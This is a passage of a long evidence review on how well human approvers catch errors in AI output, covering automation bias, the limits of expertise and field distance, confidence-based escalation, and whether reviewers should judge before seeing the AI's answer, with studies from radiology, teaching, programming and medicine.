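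Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans. Without the tool, they rated the falsely marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, but with the tool they did so in 7. The number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these spots rose from 9 to 21 with the tool. Three qualified general radiologists changed less, going from 18 such ratings to 14, a drop that could be chance. Three specialists in brain imaging gave 19 such ratings both times and recommended slightly fewer MRI scans with the tool.

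The trainees also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the specialists went from 94% to 97%. A trainee who believed every mark would produce the same pattern, because the tool had marked the real aneurysms in the test as well as the false ones. That strategy would work badly in practice, because false alarms would outnumber correct detections by almost nine to one. This ratio is based on Kim and colleagues' assumption that 2% of people have an aneurysm and on published accuracy figures for such software.

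It is unclear why the specialists resisted false marks when the veterans in the mammography experiment accepted most of the wrong categories. With only three specialists, the difference may be due to chance. It may also be that one kind of output is easier to check than the other. Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when the output points to a specific finding that the clinician can easily inspect, and less well when it is a conclusion, since checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Someone who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can look at the marked spot and recognise another one. A BI-RADS category is a graded judgement, so a category one step away from the right one may look quite reasonable. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet tested it directly. Even in perceptual tasks, experience doesn't always help, and it made no difference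 in a trial of diagnosis from heart sounds.

### Findings the AI did not mark

Kim and colleagues did not test whether specialists would find an aneurysm that the AI had missed. Their readers' comments give some reason for doubt. Many readers trusted that the makers of a commercial product had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about missed aneurysms. The specialists also read the scans 23% faster with the tool, and they may have saved some of that time by looking more briefly at vessels it had not marked.

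Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that tested whether readers catch breast cancers that AI misses. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 screening cases with and without AI prompts. Working unaided, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with AI support they found only 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time when the AI had not flagged them.

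Professional readers could find most of these cancers, but missed many of them when they had an AI's view of the image. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. If it holds up, an organisation should be careful about assuming that a reviewer who catches false marks will also catch omissions, which leave no marked spot to inspect. Some of the aneurysm readers said that radiologists should deliberately check every segment of the arteries.

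### Knowing that a mark is wrong and leaving it

Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to recommend a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk. Some of the more experienced readers had this worry. They would recognize the AI's error but not act on it. Legal fears can therefore cancel much of the benefit of experience, because the patient gets the unnecessary scan whether or not the reader spots the error.

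People also leave errors in place when they have nothing to fear. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, designed an experiment in which spotting the error took almost no expertise. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece, who had taught for about 20 years on average, and showed each of them one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

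When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and about 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, wider with the AI label than with the human label. When the original mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

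The errors that remained after review are more worrying than the effect of the label, which has drawn most of the attention. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. Experienced teachers reviewed the work with the answers in front of them, but their average mark was still off by about 1.5 points when the original was too harsh and about 1.8 points when it was too lenient, no matter who had supposedly given the original mark.

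Some of this may not be error. Several teachers wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life when they grade, so they may not have based their marks on the list alone. They also had little at stake, as the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey. But neither point explains why the label mattered, because the researchers assigned it at random.

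The effect of the label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), since one might expect people who are comfortable with AI to be its best critics. The comparisons between groups are much less certain than the overall effect, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the ranges of uncertainty overlap. This evidence is too weak to justify a school choosing its reviewers by age.

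It is also uncertain why teachers deferred more to a harsh algorithm than to a harsh colleague. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. In the statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for much of the effect. But teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the algorithm because it seemed more competent.

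### When reviewers correct an AI more readily than a colleague

Radiologists in Strasbourg were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulated screening programmes in which two people read every mammogram. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms of all 220 women, and could accept or remove the first reader's marks or add their own. In half the cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI.

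For first readings that were equally right or wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when the first reader was the AI. Most of this advantage came from removing the AI's false marks. Knowing who or what had made the first reading also raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.6.

This greater scrutiny also led the second readers to remove 13 marks that correctly showed a cancer, all of them made by the AI. It did not make up for the AI's weaker first readings. The AI correctly cleared 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one.

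The experiments in Strasbourg and Greece compared different things, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. In Greece, every teacher with a harsh mark saw the same one, so only the label could cause the difference. In Strasbourg, the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes. The AI often marked harmless specks of calcium, and some of these marks were easy to dismiss. The second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the AI made more of the easily dismissed errors than the human readers did, the second readers would have corrected it more often even if they trusted both equally. For six of the 13 cancers they wrongly dismissed, nobody had told them that the first reader was an AI, so distrust of AI cannot be the whole explanation.

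The second readers also knew more than the teachers about the AI they were checking. Before the study they had a half-hour session with ten sample cases and received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Two of the four had used the system at work. The teachers knew only that an algorithm had given the mark, and had to guess whether it tended to be harsh, lenient or neither. The word "AI" may make people defer when they have only a general impression of what AI can do, and look harder when they know how a particular system fails. Neither experiment varied the briefing, so this is a guess. An organisation could test it with little effort by briefing half of its reviewers.

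The four second readers in the Strasbourg study had between 3 and 18 years of experience and behaved broadly alike, but the researchers say the study was too small to show whether senior readers corrected the AI more often than junior ones. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

### Training in AI

If reviewers defer because they don't know how AI systems fail, training in AI might help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians,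 the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Other physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only three of the six recommendations the second group saw were flawed, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in those cases, and by about 28 points if it had no effect on the other three. The group with flawed advice named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

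The trial shows that training did not make physicians immune to AI errors. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether training helped. Without it, physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

It is also unclear how much of the harm is specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. On this reading, the 14 points mostly measure the effect of wrong advice, whatever its source. The teacher experiment suggests that the source can still matter somewhat, at least for harsh marks. But even there the label moved the average mark by only 0.3 points, while the errors that remained under both labels were several times larger.

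Approvers may accept wrong AI advice because they have too much faith in machines, or because they are bad at rejecting plausible advice from any source. In either case, an AI system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of approvers, so for someone designing an approval process, the cause matters mainly when choosing a remedy. Teaching people about machines should help if they trust machines too much, but people who are bad at rejecting plausible advice in general need a way to identify which advice to doubt.

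*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case that showed how accurate three other language models judged the advice to be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Since the case-by-case warnings came from other AI systems, the gain does not mean that the physicians had become better at noticing errors themselves. It does suggest that they could use a warning about a particular case.

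Long practice in a field may not help at all when an error is unlike anything the field has taught people to recognise. Digital Health Insights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which physicians treated imaginary patients whom an AI system had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were actually equally sensitive, and the physicians could have worked this out from who recovered, but they still judged the medicine less effective for those classified as less sensitive. In a second experiment the medicine did nothing, and the physicians didn't notice that either. An earlier study of lay people had found much the same results.

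The medicine was fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of similar patients against which to check the AI. They would have had to keep track of outcomes and compare the groups, a skill that seeing patients one at a time does little to develop. Many AI errors take this kind of comparison to detect. Sánchez gives the example of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. As with the pneumonia algorithm that Price describes, clinicians who saw one patient at a time could hardly have discovered this.

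### Experienced people who make good work worse

Approvers also do harm when they edit or reject correct outputs, and a better AI system gives them more correct outputs to spoil. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendors' contracts or revising a financial report. Almost 80% of the participants had at least three years of experience. Each worked either alone or with one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experts graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the participant's pay.

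Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and made people considerably faster. But when Merali compared models, he found that those trained with more computing power produced steadily better work on their own without helping people produce better work. The strongest models scored above 6 alone, while people scored around 4.3 with any of the models on the tasks where this comparison was possible. Someone with one of the strongest models would often have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged.

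Merali thinks that people aim for a certain standard and stop once they reach it, but the trial was not designed to show why quality stayed flat. The participants may have prompted the models badly, used only parts of the answers, or rewritten good passages to fit their own idea of good work. They were also producing work rather than approving someone else's, so the trial did not measure how often approvers catch errors. The finding that quality stayed flat is uncertain too, because the trial covered only 13 models and the results for individual models were noisy. Still, it is a reason for concern about approvers who routinely edit. If the AI's draft is better than what the approver would have written, edits that bring it closer to the approver's own style or habits will tend to make it worse.

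Physicians have had similar difficulty using a strong model. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An article in Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found the same pattern. When the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, but when people were better, the combination did better than people alone.

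Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, which they were not. These findings are compatible with the evidence that people accept too much from AI, because a radiologist who discounts AI in general can still follow it on a particular scan where it is wrong. It helps to know when to follow the AI, and a general attitude of trust or distrust does not provide that knowledge.

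The meta-analysis also implies that a given level of experience becomes less useful as AI improves, since a person adds most where they are better than the system. A reviewer with five years of practice who might have improved a weak model's output might now make a strong model's output worse. Such a reviewer could still be valuable for catching rare errors that the model makes and a person would not. But they would have to leave most of the model's work alone to avoid doing harm elsewhere, and the average grades in Merali's trial suggest that people find this difficult.

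### What experienced reviewers still miss

Experience within a field helps most with visible errors of a familiar kind. In the mammography experiment, it more than doubled the rate at which radiologists corrected wrong suggestions, and in the aneurysm study it seemed to remove the effect of false marks. But even the veterans in the mammography experiment chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

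The Strasbourg study allows a similar calculation for second readers with 3 to 18 years of experience. Across AI and human first readings, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They therefore caught 48% of all errors, but only 38% of missed cancers. They also wrongly overturned about 5% of correct readings. Cancers were far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, so these rates may not hold in a clinic, where readers are less alert to cancer.

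An organisation that finds such catch rates too low might add another experienced reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. The second readers in Strasbourg found 88% of all the cancers in the study. If their misses had been unrelated to those of the first readers, they would have found about 46 of the 52 cancers that the first readers missed, but they found only 20. Some of the other 32 were probably hard for anyone to see. The second readers also saw the first reader's marks before they decided, and may have assumed that an unmarked breast was safe. The study cannot separate these two causes, but either way, a second reviewer adds much less protection than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

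Reviewers who tend to miss different things would catch more between them. In Strasbourg, at least one human first reader missed 15 of the 95 cancers, four of which were asymmetries or slightly denser areas of tissue. The AI missed eight cancers, seven of them masses, but none of the asymmetries. With so few cases the difference could be partly luck, but Sossavi and colleagues cite larger studies in which AI and radiologists also missed different cancers. A second radiologist with the same training as the first will often overlook the same faint asymmetry, however long both have practised.

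## Approving work outside one's own field

The radiologists in Strasbourg were checking mammograms, which they read for a living. The site manager with the pickling job has as many years of practice, but none with acid. Few researchers have directly tested how well people check work outside their field by giving the same flawed AI output to people inside and outside the relevant field and counting the errors each group catches. Two studies of knowledge distance instead measure how well people produce work with AI, so they are only indirect evidence about approval.

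### Programmers writing about investing

In 2024, 78 employees of IG Group, a British derivatives trading company, each planned and then wrote an article about investing, a task normally done by the web analysts who write for the company's website. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these analysts with 26 marketing specialists, whose work is related, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work is not. The plan set out the article's structure, keywords and main points. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tool.

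Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades, out of five, of the people who had the tool:

| Group | Plan | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that, without the tool, the web analysts planned significantly better than both other groups. With the tool, all three groups planned about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote articles about as good as the web analysts' articles, but the technology specialists' articles were about 13% worse than those of the other two groups.

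Bojinov, who worked on the experiment, and Candelon think the plan was easier because it follows a template. The AI can fill in a template well, and a newcomer can judge whether the suggestions are reasonable. Writing the article took many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what would appeal to readers, and the technology specialists made them as if they were writing technical documentation. They cut "marketing spin" whose value they didn't recognise, shortened articles below the length that works best for search engines, and removed the lines that invite readers to take the next step. One data scientist admitted to not fully understanding what the AI was doing and to adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

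Those cuts would be false alarms if an approver made them, because the technology specialists mistook good passages for bad ones. Outsiders who review AI work may therefore spoil correct outputs as well as miss wrong ones. A hazard assessment resembles both of the tasks at IG. The site manager can see that it has all the headings in the template, but judging whether the first-aid section is complete requires knowledge of one particular acid. A good template may even make the gap harder to suspect.

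The experiment was small. If about half of the 12 web analysts had the tool, their averages rest on around six people. The technology specialists may also have written worse articles as much because they lack practice in writing as because they lack marketing knowledge. The tool dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect that the point at which AI stops helping outsiders will move as the technology improves. A stronger model would probably write a better first draft, but a software developer could still delete the best parts of it.

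### Knowing the subject and knowing the code

A job title is only a rough guide to how far a task lies from a person's knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates expertise in the task itself. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user's grasp of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching an unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong.

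The model also classified whether each user had succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions of similar value, on the same kind of work and subject, in the same month, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into visible trouble, novices recovered and reached verified success 4% of the time, and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

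Being a programmer mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that mastery adds only a little. If the same holds for approval, someone with basic training in acid work could check the pickling assessment for the site manager's company nearly as well as a chemist.

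The result is hard to carry over, though, because a session with a silent defect can still count as a verified success. The defect passes the tests, and a user who hasn't noticed it will confirm that the work is done. People who can't read code may miss more of these defects than programmers do, in which case the true gap between occupations is wider than five points. The expertise ratings are also somewhat circular. The model based them partly on what users asked Claude to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, using the same transcript it used to judge success. A user may therefore look more expert just because the session is going well.

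### Different professions facing the same errors

Medicine comes closest to a direct test. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system. This did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy.

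Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. On average, then, the radiologists caught about 50% of the wrong advice and the others about 38%. The groups seem to have differed more in false alarms, where a physician went wrong despite correct advice. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 38 points higher among the others, so the false alarm rate must have been roughly 10% for the radiologists and 25% for the others.

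Together, those rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the other physicians. This rough estimate suggests that the 12-point gap in catch rates understates how much better the radiologists could tell good advice from bad. The physicians' own ratings of the advice also support this, since the radiologists marked wrong advice down by 1.0 points on average and the others by only 0.4. Emergency medicine is close to radiology when it comes to chest X-rays, and nobody has run the same experiment with, say, dermatologists, so it is unknown how quickly the ability declines in fields further from radiology.

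A simulation at Lausanne University Hospital shows that distance can differ from one error to the next within the same task. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin. There was no AI involved. The researchers had planted four errors in the room and set up four further hazards that careful staff would avoid. The results for three of these eight items differed significantly between professions:

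| Item | Nurses and healthcare assistants (62 pairs) | Physicians (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the drug had expired | 69% | 46% |
| Chose the right type of syringe | 77% | 33% |
| Noticed the patient's recorded opioid allergy | 47% | 75% |

Both groups got a median of six of the eight items right, so a single score would have hidden the differences on individual items. Nurses and physicians may each have noticed what their daily work had taught them to look for, since nurses handle the bottles and syringes, while physicians must consider allergies when they prescribe. With only 24 pairs of physicians and many comparisons, some of these differences may be partly due to chance.

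This pattern matters when choosing a second approver. Suppose two pairs check the morphine separately, and what one pair misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two pairs of nurses would together notice the allergy 72% of the time, while a pair of nurses and a pair of physicians would notice it 87% of the time. The mixed team would do slightly worse on the expired drug, noticing it 83% of the time compared with 90% for the nurses. Mixing professions therefore helps considerably with errors the nurses tend to miss, despite a small loss on those they tend to catch. Real misses are probably related, as they were among the readers in Strasbourg, so all four percentages are likely too high.

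Some errors are hard for every profession to catch. In an experiment by Knewton Sakata and colleagues, 25 doctors, 29 nurses and 20 pharmacists reviewed the same simulated intensive-care chart, which contained 14 safety problems. According to *Safety Issues May Be Missed in EHR Reviews*, all three professions recognized the problems poorly, and no problem was spotted by everyone. Wang, Banda and Rodwin (2022) found in *Room of hazards* that nurses identified more of the hazards in a simulated patient room than physicians and other staff, but that all groups struggled with omissions and with hazards that take two steps of reasoning. The missing gel is an omission that takes two steps to find, because the reviewer must connect pickling to hydrofluoric acid and then the acid to the gel.

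Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind in law or process safety. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewers can find an omission in an AI-drafted legal document only by redoing the work. It cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore appeals court decisions that bind the judge's court. A lawyer who practises in another state would presumably be the least likely to notice these omissions.

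A test of how well people review AI work outside their own field would not be hard to design. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. With an added group of reviewers from an unrelated profession, the study would have directly measured how distance from the field affects approval.

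### Where programmers' checks break down

These comparisons show that outsiders miss more, or miss different things, but they don't show at which step outsiders fail. The best evidence on that is an experiment with programmers of varying skill. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks everyone had to run. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

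One task was to calculate what each club member owed from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of what people typed, ran and asked the agent to work out how far each attempt got:

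| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmer did something beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those it was something like rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Of the 43 defects that escaped, 29 got through before the programmer had tested any risk specific to the task. Programmers did much better at the later steps. Of the 40 attempts that tested a specific risk, 35 produced evidence of the defect. The programmer recognised it in 30 of those and fixed it in 26, a success rate close to 87% at each step.

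The programmers' main difficulty was thinking of the right question, and the site manager has the same difficulty. The strength of this conclusion about the programmers depends on the researchers' judgement of which checks were general and which were specific. A second researcher independently coded a quarter of the material and agreed 75% of the time.

Between the two rounds of tasks, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They did extra checks about as often in the second round (91% of tasks, compared with 92% in the first), but they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks were specific, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, but the result still suggests that people who learn they have missed something can improve without learning a new field, at least when they already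 have the basic knowledge.

More skilled programmers fixed considerably more of the silent defects. The six self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. These groups were small. The beginners fixed about two of 12 defects and the advanced group about eight of 14, so a few different outcomes would have changed the percentages substantially. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably better at catching its errors than people who rarely did.

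Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no such benefit from skill. They showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted who did well.

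The results by skill in the smaller study could be a fluke, but the difference between the tasks might also matter. Kaufman and Murali's participants answered an online survey, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code on examples they chose, and skilled programmers may be especially good at choosing them. Everyone in both experiments could read Python, so the results show how people with less practice in a field perform. People outside the field would probably do worse than the beginners.

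### Why "escalate when unsure" is not enough

Telling approvers to pass work to a specialist whenever they feel unsure works only if they feel unsure when they are about to miss something, and the programmers mostly didn't. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Only one of 12 people caught the most elusive defect, but average confidence on that task was 4.08. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

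If every approver with a confidence of 3 or below had passed the task to a specialist who never missed anything, the specialist would have received nine of the 43 escaped defects. The catch rate would have risen from 39% to 52%. Approvers with confidence above 3 would still have approved the work containing the other 34 defects.

Kaufman and Murali's programmers were also about equally confident, at around 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. Some saw a plain-English explanation next to the assertion. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were more confident than people who saw no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99) and less accurate than people who saw a complete one. An AI draft with a clear but incomplete explanation could therefore make an approver less likely to escalate.

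The physicians in the X-ray experiment did better in this respect. Both the radiologists and the other physicians were significantly less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. This may be because a physician who looks at an X-ray forms an impression of it and feels a conflict when the advice differs, though nobody has tested this explanation. A programmer who has left the whole task to an agent has no version of their own for the agent's code to conflict with, and the site manager is in the same position with the acid.

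Senior people may pose a particular risk. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) proposes that experts learn how far to trust their judgement from years of feedback in their own field, and that this confidence carries over to problems that look similar but work differently. The resemblance makes them less likely to sense that they don't know something. On this theory, the site manager would be more likely to ask for help with an assessment in an unfamiliar format than with one that reads like the hundreds they have signed before.

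People can also fail to doubt an output because they don't know how AI goes wrong. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early court cases about invented citations repeatedly said they had been "unaware" that AI could fabricate information, or had thought of it as something like a legal database. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the scholars who assessed AI answers in their own fields did not check the references. The paper suggests that they did not know invented citations were a common fault and did not have time to check. Telling the lawyers to escalate when unsure would have changed little, because by their own account they had no doubts.

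Approvers have some sense of how well they checked, even if their confidence is not very informative. Sixteen of the programmers caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, out of five, on the task where they caught the defect. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, so a company could not set one threshold for everybody. Successful attempts also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although part of that time must have gone into fixing the defect.

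A visible failure can make people more suspicious, but perhaps not for long. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people were in the second situation. If the pattern holds, an approver who has recently missed an error that then became visible will check the next draft more carefully, but will return to their usual level of scrutiny by the one after that.

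It seems safer to base escalation on the work than on the approver's feelings. A company could require that any assessment involving pickling goes to someone who has handled the acid, however confident the site manager is. That could mean a long list of triggers and many delays, and whoever writes the list could leave out a trade, just as the AI left out the gel. An easier addition would be to ask approvers to write down one specific way the draft could be wrong and how they checked for it, and to escalate if they can't. In 29 of the 43 failures, the programmers had made no such check. This request would not have helped the five who tested for the wrong problem, and no experiment has yet shown whether the others would have thought of the right problem.

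## Whether to judge before seeing the AI's answer

Approvers who are asked to name one way a draft could be wrong can still read the draft first. Independent-first review is more demanding because they must record their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers have proposed it for years as a remedy for automation bias, but recent trials have produced conflicting results. The difference between what reviewers know and whether they stick to it explains much of that conflict.

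### The case for judging first

The main argument for judging first is that people are prone to anchoring, where the first information they get pulls their later judgements towards it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans Amazon product descriptions, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. On a five-point scale, the AI summary shifted people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also rated the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so people may not notice that an AI's answer has anchored them.

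An approver who sees the answer first may also skip the work that would have revealed the error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which AI suggestions had helped or harmed people's answers. On tedious questions that a careful person could answer alone, even a wrong suggestion seemed to act as a shortcut that replaced careful reasoning. On other questions, a suggestion drew people's attention to the relevant passage and helped them check it. Approvers don't get that help while the AI's answer is hidden.

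Judging first also makes disagreement visible. If a radiologist records a spot as benign and the AI then flags it as suspicious, somebody has to decide which judgment is right. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may never form the opinion that the spot is benign, and then the disagreement goes unnoticed.

Recording the approver's first answer also helps explain errors discovered later. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes people who keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice from people who give it up. Without a record of that answer, a manager who finds an error the approver let through can't tell whether the approver lacked the knowledge or had it and deferred to the AI. An approver who lacked the knowledge needs help or a replacement, while one who deferred may only need a better procedure. But when the approver and the AI agree from the start, the record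 doesn't show whether the approver would have relied on the AI.

One objection to judging first is that people can become anchored to the answer they recorded, and may defend it against good advice as stubbornly as against bad.

### Early experiments

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that made cognitive forcing popular in AI research. Online, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. A simulated AI got a quarter of the meals wrong. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

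On the meals that the AI got wrong, people who worked without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately did so only 8% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, still much lower than for people who worked without the AI.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56% when people saw the suggestion immediately). The gain on the AI's errors must therefore have been offset by a loss on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that people were right on roughly 67% of those meals, compared with 72% without forcing. The 27% also combines the three forms of forcing, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging first in particular.

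Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested professionals on their own kind of work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

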